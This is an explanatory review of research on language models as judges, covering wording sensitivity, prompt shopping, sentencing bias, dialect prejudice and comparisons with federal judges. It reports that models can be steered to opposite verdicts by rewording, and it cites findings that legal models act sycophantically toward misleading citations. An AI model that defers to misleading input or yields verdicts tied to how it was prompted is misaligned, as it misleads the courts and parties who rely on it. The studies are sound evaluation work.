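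The researchers tested 14 openly available models, from GPT-2 to 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, along with a 2023 version of GPT-4. They compared how probable each possible answer was as the first token.

In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the nine answers did not all agree. The amount of disagreement varied widely between models. The smallest Llama model trained to follow instructions split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, the same split a model would produce if it ignored the case. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in all nine phrasings on only five disputes, but on average 7.4 of its nine answers agreed.

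Some of the swings were large. When the researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to agree that the person was not covered, rather than that the person was covered, the share of claims it treated as covered changed by 44 percentage points. The change was 46 points for the version trained to follow instructions.

Many of the contradictions came from awkwardly worded questions. Four phrasings produced 67% of the minority answers: the two that asked whether the model disagreed, the one that asked it to agree with a negative statement, and the list with "covered" first. With those four excluded, GPT-4 was fully consistent on 92 of the 138 disputes, and all 15 models together were consistent about a third of the time. The plain yes-or-no question, which is probably closest to what a judge would type, produced only 3% of the minority answers.

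Double negatives confuse people too, and "no" in reply to "Is Steve not covered?" can mean that he isn't covered. People in the survey answered only one form of the question, so the results don't show whether they would have been more consistent than the models.

But confusion about negatives cannot explain the effect of reordering the options. The models gave the minority verdict 809 times when "covered" came first and 493 times when the list was reversed, so reversing the list changed the verdict in at least 316 of the 2,070 combinations, or 15%.

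### Comparison with 1,338 people

The survey had 1,338 American participants, all native English speakers, and collected about 30 answers per dispute. In 84 of the 138 disputes, most respondents thought the claim was covered. Purushothama and colleagues found that three models gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question in all 138 disputes, and three others gave the same answer in at least 127.

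They then used *R*² to measure how well each model's probabilities predicted the share of people who considered a claim covered. *R*² is 1 if the probabilities account for all the differences between disputes and 0 if they account for none. With the best phrasing for each model, *R*² was 0.60 for GPT-4, 0.52 for the largest instruction-trained Llama and at most 0.27 for every other model. For one of the negative phrasings, the large Llama's probabilities moved in the opposite direction from people's answers.

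GPT-4 matched the majority of people on 83% of disputes when the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. Purushothama and colleagues think one error in six cases is too many for a court. They also cite a study by Eric Martínez, in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from decided cases. Martínez draws the opposite conclusion, because the courts in his comparison matched the public's view no better.

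Some of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the people surveyed may come from the prompts. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17% of people did. But the prompt directed GPT-4 to the meaning of "internal source", which fits a bathtub in the house. The survey asked people only whether the policy covered the claim, and many may have noticed that paint isn't water.

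### Choosing the most useful wording

If the wording can change the answer, a lawyer could try several prompts and show the court only the one that helped. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues made small edits to Newsom's two questions to try to produce the opposite judgment. They succeeded, which shows that such manipulation is possible. But they were looking for failures in only two cases, so their results don't show how often it would work.

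In a larger test, Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* used Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and measured how much models' probabilities varied across them. Judgments depended heavily on the phrasing, the model and the method used to extract an answer.

Choi reported how widely the probabilities spread. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) uses his numbers to estimate how often the verdict itself would change. The estimates for GPT-4.1 are at most 1.8% of paraphrases in one dispute and 3.0% in another, 2% to 9% in a third, and 28% to 52% and 31% to 47% in the other two. Arbel and Hoffman note that all five disputes came from the most contested questions that reach appeals courts.

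These estimates are reassuring for a judge who asks one question in good faith about one of the steadier disputes, but less so if an interested party chooses the wording. Even at a rate of 1.8%, 36 of the 2,000 paraphrases would produce the other verdict, and the party would need to find only one. The paraphrases also reworded the whole dispute, sometimes substantially, so some of the changes in verdict may have been justified.

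The results also depended on how the model's answer was measured. In one dispute, Arbel and Hoffman estimate that the verdict changed in at least 28% of paraphrases on a measure based on token probabilities, but in at most 3.5% on Choi's other measure of confidence. They argue that this gap makes Choi's results hard to interpret. The gap is also a problem for anyone who wants to use a model in court, because the two sides could choose different measures.

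### The case for using models anyway

Choi's five disputes came from *Generative Interpretation*, a 2024 article in which Arbel and Hoffman proposed using models to interpret contracts. They argue that models should be compared with current practice, in which judges rely on their own intuition and on dictionaries, and a lawyer who dislikes one dictionary's definition can cite another. A model doesn't have to be perfect to improve on this. Its sensitivity to wording is also easier to measure, since a court can run 2,000 versions of a question through a model but cannot do the same with a judge.

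This argument works best if both sides disclose their prompts and can test each other's. Arbel and Hoffman also suggest that parties name a model in the contract, which would prevent them from shopping for one after a dispute arises. But if the clause named only the model, the parties could still choose the wording of their prompts.

Arbel and Hoffman's comparison of models with people is less convincing. They say that the models varied less than people did when Choi asked both about the ordinary meaning of contested terms, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. But by their own figures, three models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 points away from the average human answer, about the same as a typical individual's, which were 21 to 23 points away. More importantly, a judge looking for the ordinary meaning wants to know that average. On these questions, a model was about as good a guide to it as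 one randomly chosen person, and a small survey would be better.

In *Deleon*, Newsom makes the more modest claim that models are a possible aid alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools. An imperfect source can still be useful in that role if its mistakes differ from those of the other sources.

Asking several models the same question may add less evidence than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. Arbel and Hoffman hid one clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and asked six models to predict it from four options. The models were right 87% of the time, but all six were wrong on five of the clauses, and on two of those five they all chose the same wrong answer. Agreement between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent sources.

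### Evidence from newer models

Purushothama and colleagues chose models that, apart from GPT-4, had little training beyond predicting text. They wanted to test Newsom's argument that the sheer amount of training text makes models useful. Their results count against it, but are weaker evidence about the products a judge would use today, because none of the 15 models was a reasoning model and each had to answer immediately. The researchers acknowledge that their results may underestimate what models can do.

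A 2026 follow-up by Dawson Petersen and two of the original researchers used similar disputes and fewer phrasings. In that study, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still did not track people's judgments closely.

Arbel and Hoffman ran a simpler wording test with 145 recent contracts. They described a dispute and asked in separate sessions whether one party should win and whether the other should. The answers were compatible about 85% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman did not report how often answers changed when the same question was repeated, so some of the remaining 15% may be due to run-to-run instability.

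Their main experiment is stronger evidence of ability because it has a correct answer. They hid a clause in three real contracts and asked what it had said. Ordinary people were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 88%. But the task was to predict what the parties had written, so it does not show how well a model can tell what ordinary people mean by "landscaping". Knowledge of standard contracts also helps with the task, and in the larger set of 119 contracts, accuracy fell to about 60% when the hidden clause departed from the usual legal or market rule.

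*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) finds that legal models are sensitive to superficial formatting and tend to trust misleading citations. It also finds that this tendency is stronger in larger models, so increasing size alone may not solve the problem.

Other comparisons between models and the public concern what people consider reasonable rather than what a word means. Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) finds that models' legal judgments shift in the same direction as ordinary people's, but often by a larger or smaller amount. For example, the models gave social norms even more weight than people did when judging whether someone had been careless.

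*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares people's and models' answers to 25 questions about reasonableness. The answers were broadly similar, but the models' were significantly higher or lower than people's on 19 questions, and the gap was extreme on four of those. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. The models also leaned more toward the government and corporations than people did.

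The models' answers were more uniform than people's, which is a problem for Newsom's comparison with a survey. Thirty similar answers from chatbots may make a meaning look settled when the public is divided over it.

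## Tests that change irrelevant facts in criminal cases

Prison sentences are numbers, so researchers can measure even small effects of irrelevant facts. The largest test of this kind is JudiFair, which Hu and colleagues built from Chinese criminal judgments. They found that irrelevant facts, such as the defendant's savings or the judge's age, systematically shifted the sentences that 14 of 15 models gave. Most of these shifts were small compared with the models' ordinary errors.

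### How JudiFair changes a judgment

The researchers took 1,100 real judgments and chose 65 kinds of fact that should not affect the sentence. Some describe the defendant or the victim, such as sex, religion and savings. Others concern the lawyers, the judge or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. Together they have 161 possible values, which gives 177,100 versions of the cases (161 × 1,100).

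Each version added the chosen fact in one short statement, such as "Defendant is female", and left the rest of the case unchanged. Sometimes the added statement contradicted the judgment, for example by moving a city crime to the countryside. The prompt then told the model to treat the statement as true. It also told the model to act as a judge, to assume that any mitigating factor not mentioned was absent, and to give a sentence in months without explaining it.

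In addition to the exclusion of bribery, the age test left out defendants under 18 or over 75, because Chinese law has special rules for them. Some of the remaining facts may still be relevant. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model given "Case is heard by higher people's court" may infer that the crime was worse than the description suggests.

### The three measures

Inconsistency is a weighted average of flip rates:

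$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\sum_l w_l\,p_l}{\sum_l w_l}$$

Here *p*ₗ is the share of judgments in which the model's output changes when fact *l* changes, and *w*ₗ is a weight based on the number of usable judgments for that fact.

The researchers fit the regression for bias separately for each model and each kind of fact:

$$\ln(\text{sentence}+1)=\gamma+\sum_j \alpha_j T_j+\beta_{\text{case}}+\varepsilon$$

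*T*ⱼ is 1 if the version contains value *j* of the fact and 0 otherwise. The term β gives each case its own baseline, so the regression compares only versions of the same case. The coefficient α is the average shift. If α is 0.05, a sentence of 24 months becomes (24 + 1) × e^0.05 − 1, or about 25.3 months.

For unequal error, the researchers replace the left side of this equation with the gap in months between the model's sentence and the real one:

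$$|\text{predicted}-\text{actual}|=\gamma+\sum_j \alpha_j T_j+\beta_{\text{case}}+\varepsilon$$

A positive α now means that the model is less accurate when the case contains that value.

### Which facts changed the sentence

The researchers tested 15 models at temperature zero and a sixteenth, DeepSeek V3, only at temperature 1. Among those 15, inconsistency ranged from 7.5% for GLM-4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B, with a median of 17.3%. The number of facts with a significant effect ranged from 12 for LFM 40B to 39 for Phi 4.

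The table applies some of the larger estimates to a case that would otherwise bring 24 months.

| Change to the case | Model | Coefficient | New sentence (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant has no savings instead of a million yuan | Mistral NeMo | −0.128 | 21.0 |
| Defendant is a woman instead of a man | Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.108 | 26.9 |
| Defendant is a woman instead of a man | Phi 4 | −0.030 | 23.3 |
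| A high court hears the case instead of a primary court | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.091 | 26.4 |
| Judge has no savings instead of a million yuan | Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.117 | 27.1 |
| Judge has no savings instead of a million yuan | LFM 7B | −0.513 | 14.0 |

The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in most models, and nearly all of these gave the shorter sentence to the defendant with no savings. Court level and pretrial restrictions on the defendant's liberty were also among the most influential facts. All the significant effects listed for court level were toward longer sentences in higher courts. The victim's age mattered in only one model. Demographic facts had a larger number of significant effects than other facts, and the judge's characteristics had especially many.

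In Hu and colleagues' detailed results, at least six models gave women significantly longer sentences than men, while three gave them shorter ones. These results do not support their conclusion that women generally received more lenient sentences. They also conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts. However, most of the significant effects of ethnicity favoured defendants from ethnic minorities, whereas earlier work they cite found discrimination against minorities in Chinese sentencing.

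These effects are small compared with the models' overall inaccuracy. The proposed sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence. A proposal that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so many proposals must have been far too long. This also helps explain why bias and unequal error tended to occur together. If a proposed sentence is already too long, any fact that lengthens it also increases the error.

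### Noise and chance findings

The study does not report how often answers changed when the same query was rerun, although the researchers ran queries three times each in a pilot. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore be variation between runs. This variation can be large: at temperature 1, Nova Lite's inconsistency rose from 18.6% to 83.7%, although the changed facts were the same.

Random variation affects the bias estimates less, because it mostly cancels out over about a thousand cases. A reaction to the wording would not cancel out, since each value has only one standard wording. For instance, real judgments do not mention a judge's savings, so a model may react to how unusual the mention is. Testing several phrasings of each fact would have addressed this.

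The researchers also had to deal with many comparisons. After setting aside one reference value for each kind of fact, they had 96 effects to test per model. At a significance threshold of 10%, about ten would look significant by chance. They therefore calculated the probability of getting at least *k* significant results if no fact had any effect:

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{m=k}^{96}\binom{96}{m}(0.1)^m(0.9)^{96-m}$$

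For LFM 40B, which had 12 significant results, this probability was 25%. For the other 14 models it was close to zero. The formula assumes the tests are independent, but they aren't, because they reuse the same judgments. Still, dependence is unlikely to explain 30 or more significant results when ten are expected. The calculation can show that some of a model's effects are real, but not which ones, so up to about ten of any model's significant facts could be false alarms.

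### Why accuracy and bias might rise together

Less consistent models had fewer significant biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness hides bias, and their temperature test supports this. When they raised Phi 4's temperature from 0 to 1, its inconsistency rose from 17% to 77%, and the number of facts that significantly affected its decisions fell from 39 to 12. A bias hidden by randomness may still affect defendants.

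The comparison between models is weaker evidence because it depends on LFM 40B and a version of DeepSeek R1, the only two models with inconsistency above 50%. Without them, the correlation weakens from −0.62 to about −0.24, which could easily arise by chance with 13 models.

The researchers also found that more accurate models showed more bias. This can happen when a model learns from biased judgments. Suppose courts gave men 30 months and women 24 for the same crime. A model that proposed 27 months for everyone would be off by three months each time, while a model that copied the courts' pattern would match every sentence but give men six months more than women.

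The judge's identity, a legally irrelevant fact, helped programs predict French custody rulings. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, trained some programs each on a single judge's past decisions and another on decisions by many judges. The best single-judge programs scored up to 92.9% on a standard measure of accuracy, while the general program scored 82.6% despite having 20 to 100 times as much data.

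In JudiFair, the effect of court level fits this explanation, because real higher-level courts impose longer sentences, but the effects of sex and ethnicity mostly do not. The link between accuracy and bias also depends heavily on LFM 40B, which was both the least accurate model and the one with the fewest significant biases. Without it, the correlation between error and bias weakens from −0.70 to about −0.42 and is no longer significant.

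Model size and release date made no significant difference to bias. But the models all came out within about a year, between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized and without reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the larger reasoning models of 2026. A 2026 survey, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, praises JudiFair's method but notes that it covers only Chinese law.

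### Consistent sentences can still be biased

Two studies give a more favourable picture of models as sentencing judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases of rape and violence, and finds that the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study, finds that models' sentences were consistent across repeated runs and correlated strongly with those of real courts.

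Both results are compatible with JudiFair. A model that always adds two months for one group will still give very consistent sentences within each group. Its sentences can also be far too long and still correlate strongly with real ones, if it ranks serious crimes above minor ones. The comparison with 123 judges is also uneven, since many different people should vary more than a few models. However, *Judge AI* (2026) provides some evidence that models avoid one human weakness, reporting that sympathy for a defendant influenced human judges but not the models.

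### Dialect and guilt

A defendant's way of speaking can suggest their race even if no one states it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-2 and GPT-4. They used texts in African American English and Standardized American English, including pairs with the same meaning. In one pair, for example, one text used "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy".

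In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant when the only evidence was such a text. They convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of the standard form. In another, they had to sentence a convicted murderer to life imprisonment or death, and chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. The texts in both experiments contained no information about the crimes.

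When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious", but when it judged a speaker of African American English without being told the speaker's race, it produced words such as "suspicious" and "aggressive". Tests that only state a defendant's race could therefore miss this bias. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects or against departures from standard English could explain the results, and found that neither adequately did.

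The models had no facts about the crime, though, so they had little except the dialect to base a decision on. A full case file might reduce the effect, as clearer clinical information reduced differences in the dizziness study. These models are also old, and researchers do not appear to have repeated the criminal experiments on the leading models of 2026.

Later work has found a possible reason why training may not remove the problem. Developers often use a reward model, a separate program that scores a model's answers during training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models often scored White Mainstream English higher than African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect. Their scores also matched human preferences about 4% less often on texts in the dialect. The study did not involve criminal cases.

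*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) uses models as simulated jurors and varies whether the defendant makes a statement. With a statement, Gemini 3 Flash gave a milder verdict in 15.0% of decisions and a harsher one in 5.3%. For GPT-5.5, the shares were 8.8% and 9.0%, a nearly even split that random variation could also produce. A statement can be relevant evidence, so a change of verdict is not necessarily a mistake. For example, some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's guilty verdicts mentioned inconsistencies in what the defendant had said.

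### Numbers that pull a sentence up or down

In human courts, a prosecutor's sentencing demand can act as an anchor. Englich's *Blind or Biased?* reviews experiments in which sentences and defence lawyers' recommendations both moved toward the demand. Researchers do not appear to have published a similar test on language models.

In one experiment, legal professionals threw dice, a plainly irrelevant anchor, before sentencing a shoplifter. They gave an average of 5.28 months after a total of 3 and 7.81 months after a total of 9. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) adapted this experiment for the decision model Jev in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*. They told Jev the total of two dice before presenting the same shoplifting case each time, and collected 500 responses for every total from 2 to 12.

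Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9. This 0.30-month difference is about an eighth of the difference in humans' sentences. The pattern was also uneven, since sentences fell slightly as the total rose from 2 to 4. The researchers calculated each sentence from the probabilities Jev gave to options between 3 and 9 months, so a small shift in the calculated sentence might not change the most likely option. Jev does not write text, and chatbots could give different results.

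*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring, the only bias it tested that consistently moved models in the same direction as people. Asking models to restate every number before answering slightly reduced the effect on all five anchoring questions, but the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

Whether a prosecutor's demand should affect a sentence is harder to judge than whether a dice roll should, because the prosecutor knows the case and the demand may reflect how serious it is. An anchor can also reduce bias. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked models for advice about named people, for example on buying a car. The advice was worse for names associated with women and racial minorities, but adding a relevant number to the prompt counteracted the gap. In court this would work only if the number were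 fair. If prosecutors demanded longer sentences for one group, a model that followed their demands would reproduce the difference.

### Bail, parole and asylum

Direct tests of language models on bail or parole decisions are hard to find. The closest studies test how well models predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, one factor a judge considers before release. They compare the models with COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in American courts.

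An early study, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), measures how often models wrongly predicted that a defendant would reoffend. In the largest model, this error was 1.5 times as common for Black defendants as for white defendants when the prompt left out race, and 2.21 times as common when it stated race. Some of the gap remained without race in the prompt, perhaps because other details in the record are linked to race.

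*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reports that later models overpredicted reoffending more than COMPAS or people did, and by different amounts for different racial groups. The best models came close to COMPAS in accuracy, but only when the prompt included the defendant's race. Including race usually made predictions more accurate, but a court should not use that information.

There is even less evidence on asylum. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which examines models' immigration decisions more broadly, describes bias in this area as under-explored. Human asylum decisions are a poor standard for testing models. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies that found extreme differences between asylum judges even though courts assigned cases at random. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) examines how decisions vary with the individual judge and the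 political climate. Developers training a model to match past asylum decisions could raise its accuracy by teaching it to predict which judge would hear the case.

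## Experiments on judges repeated with models

A published judgment leaves out most of what the judge read, so studies built on judgments can't show how a model and a judge would decide from the same material. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran avoided this by using models to repeat two laboratory experiments in which US federal judges had each decided a case from a full file. In the first experiment, GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges had, and in the second, GPT-5 followed it in every run. How much these results favour the models depends partly on whether the law had only one answer.

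### A war crimes appeal

The first experiment adapts the case of Momčilo Perišić, who led the Yugoslav army's general staff during the war in Bosnia. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding war crimes by supporting Bosnian Serb forces. His appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed this support specifically toward the crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave the appeal to 31 federal judges and varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent, or earlier decision, that required proof of specific direction and so favoured reversing the conviction. Others received one that did not require it. The researchers also replaced Perišić with an invented defendant, either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal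 and showed no remorse. The defendant's later conduct is meant to be irrelevant, though a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of what he had intended.

The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) found that 91 law students instead followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

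In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions 25 times, at a temperature of 0.7. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so it worked from summaries it had written. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The percentages are calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report, and include a correction to the votes of three judges whose votes contradicted their written reasons.

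| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o's rulings depended on the precedent but not significantly on the defendant. The model upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent favoured this, and still did so in 76% when the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that it generally leans toward upholding, which it may have learned because appeals courts uphold most decisions. The rulings against the precedent were not necessarily errors, since the experiment treated the precedent as persuasive rather than binding.

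The finding that sympathy swayed the judges is based on only about eight judges per version on average, and most of the effect comes from the version in which only 40% upheld the conviction. The weak effect of precedent has more support. In *Judges in the Lab*, 299 judges in seven countries decided a similar appeal, and precedent again had a barely detectable effect.

GPT-4o's decisions were also unstable. Posner and Saran gave each run a seed number to fix its random draws, and later repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds. The decision changed in 24 of them. Given how often GPT-4o ruled each way, about 20 would have changed if the seeds had no effect.

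### Attempts to make models decide like judges

Posner and Saran then changed the instructions to see whether GPT-4o could imitate the judges. They asked it to predict the votes of 25 judges, and it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version. When they told it to consider sympathy because real judges often do, the choice of defendant still made no significant difference, but the effect of precedent disappeared.

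They also asked GPT-4o to reason as a legal realist. Realists hold that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from the rules for moral or practical reasons, whereas formalists want judges to apply the rules alone. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported upholding the conviction, GPT-4o with this prompt upheld it every time and used policy arguments to defend the rule.

GPT-4o's decisions did depend on the defendant when it was asked to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been correct. It agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, and it followed the precedent more closely than before. Posner and Saran say that this brought the model closer to human judges, but the judges had agreed with the conviction less often for sympathetic defendants. The result looks more like sensitivity to wording, since only the task description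 had changed.

Other models gave mixed results on the same appeal. Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect, and its average differences from the judges and students imply that it ruled almost exactly as the precedent indicated. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as did GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4.1 showed no sympathy effect, but its rulings moved in the opposite direction from the precedent.

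Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues about sympathy because it worked from summaries. But by their own description of the materials, those cues appear only in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### A car accident in eight versions

Federal judges rarely see war crimes cases, so the second experiment uses a more ordinary dispute. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) tested 61 federal judges on it, and *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 with the same case materials. A woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving. Her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life are $750,000. She would recover the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

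Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann designed the case so that this was the state where both friends lived at the time. They varied whether the accident happened in Kansas while both lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. They also made either the injured woman or the driver more sympathetic, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

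| Court | Accident | Both lived in | More sympathetic | Expected law | Judges who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Injured woman | Kansas | 1 of 3 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Driver | Kansas | 2 of 2 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Injured woman | Nebraska | 4 of 4 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Driver | Nebraska | 3 of 4 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Injured woman | Nebraska | 7 of 13 |
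| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Driver | Nebraska | 9 of 12 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Injured woman | Kansas | 2 of 11 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Driver | Kansas | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges chose it in 32 of 61 decisions (52%), with 10 of 13 under the rule and 22 of 48 under the standard. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the more sympathetic party, so the effect of sympathy from the war crimes experiment did not reappear.

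The judges followed the expected law more often when it gave full compensation (23 of 33) than when it imposed the cap (9 of 28). Choosing Nebraska law, which gave full compensation, in every case regardless of the papers would have been right 33 times out of 61, once more than the judges were. Posner and Saran offer dislike of the cap as a plausible explanation, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

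### An unvarying answer can be wrong

Posner and Saran also gave the accident case to seven other models. None showed a sympathy effect.

| Model | Reasoning model | Followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 92% |
| GPT-4o | No | 90% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 50% |

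GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both friends lived, so it was right in every run under the South Dakota standard and wrong in every run under the Wyoming rule. Its score looks like guessing even though its answers were completely predictable. Repeating the same question would have revealed no instability, and testing only the South Dakota versions would have given it perfect accuracy.

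The same design makes GPT-5's result more convincing, because a fixed preference for one state, the place of the accident, the friends' home or full compensation would have produced the wrong answer in half the versions.

GPT-4o chose the right law in 90% of runs overall, but all of its errors came when the court was in South Dakota and the accident in Nebraska. It chose the wrong law in 21 of those 50 runs, so a driver in that position would have had a 42% chance of wrongly losing the protection of the cap.

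### Whether the judges were wrong

Klerman and Spamann treat every choice of the unexpected law as a departure from the law. Posner and Saran doubt that this is fair in South Dakota, where the standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. The legal guide that South Dakota follows says only that a shared home state is "likely" to have the closest connection. The state's highest court had applied the law of the shared home state in two earlier cases, but one side argued that those cases differed because the harm had been spread across several states.

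If the standard allows either answer, only the Wyoming decisions can count as errors. By that count, the judges followed the law 77% of the time, but there were only 13 judges, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

However, 14 of the 26 South Dakota judges who chose the unexpected law made a mistake that discretion cannot excuse. They treated the friends as living in different states because they counted the driver's later move, but the legal test is where the parties lived when the accident happened. If the other 12 decisions were legitimate, the judges' overall rate rises from 52% to 72%.

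Posner and Saran quote one judge's opinion to show how someone could reasonably prefer Kansas law, but the example may not support their point well. The opinion suggests that the driver may have lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, and their appendix lists that sentence as a factual error.

GPT-4o confused the dates in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions, about the same proportion as the judges. In seven of the 21, it also mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. None of the 17 judges who reached the same wrong result mentioned the cap in their opinions, though it could have influenced them.

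The judges also worked under conditions that probably raised their error rate. They had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

### What 200 runs can establish

Posner and Saran acknowledge that the 200 runs are repeated answers from one model, not the decisions of 200 judges. The runs show that GPT-5 was very stable on this file even at a temperature of 1, the only setting it allowed. They are weaker evidence about rare errors in any one version, because a model that erred in 11% of runs would still complete 25 runs without a mistake about one time in 20.

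Sympathy does not change the law, so the eight versions contain only four legal problems, all from the same small area of law. The task was also easier than much of a judge's work because the file included settled facts, both sides' arguments and the full text of every source they cited. Older models often changed their answers between identical runs on appeals that had divided real judges, and GPT-5's performance here does not show how it would handle such appeals.

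Posner and Saran repeated the test to address Gui and Toubia's objection that a model may infer unstated facts. The new prompt told GPT-5 about the experiment and identified the facts they had deliberately specified. GPT-5 again followed the law every time. Posner and Saran say the repeat test also addresses concerns about small changes in wording, but it used only one alternative prompt, whereas Choi tried 2,000 paraphrases of each contract dispute.

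GPT-5 could also have seen the original study in training. Posner and Saran asked it where the materials came from, and it never identified the source. This makes simple copying less likely, though a model can use what it learned without being able to name the source.

### How much judges differ

The accident experiment measures disagreement between judges directly, because all the judges in each version read identical papers. The largest group, of 13 judges, split 7 to 6, so the outcome depended almost entirely on which judge decided the case.

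Sentences also vary between judges. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) documented significant variation in one region of the federal courts. TRAC, a research group that collects federal court records, compared the median sentences of judges in the same courthouse in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, which covers 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. The medians differed by 16 months or more in half of the 159 courthouses, including five where the difference exceeded 60 months, and were identical in seven.

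These judges did not sentence the same defendants, so some of the differences may come from the cases. TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done* adds that differences between judges are sometimes justified. It describes a judge who generally gave longer sentences than most colleagues but gave white-collar offenders the lowest average sentence in the courthouse.

Results also differ between models, ranging from 50% to 100% on the accident case. If courts chose their own models, the outcome could depend on the model, as it now depends on the judge. Using one model everywhere would remove this variation but repeat that model's mistakes. If every court in Wyoming had relied on GPT-4.1, they would all have chosen the wrong law in cases like this one.

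### Should a judge consider only the rule?

Posner doubts that strict rule-following makes a good judge. In a lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" *Judge AI* also argues, at greater length, that if GPT-4o were a better judge than the professionals, the students would be too, because they decided the appeal in much the same way.

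This argument is weak because the experiment tests only one part of judging. A student who isn't fit to run a trial can correctly answer a legal question that an experienced judge gets wrong.

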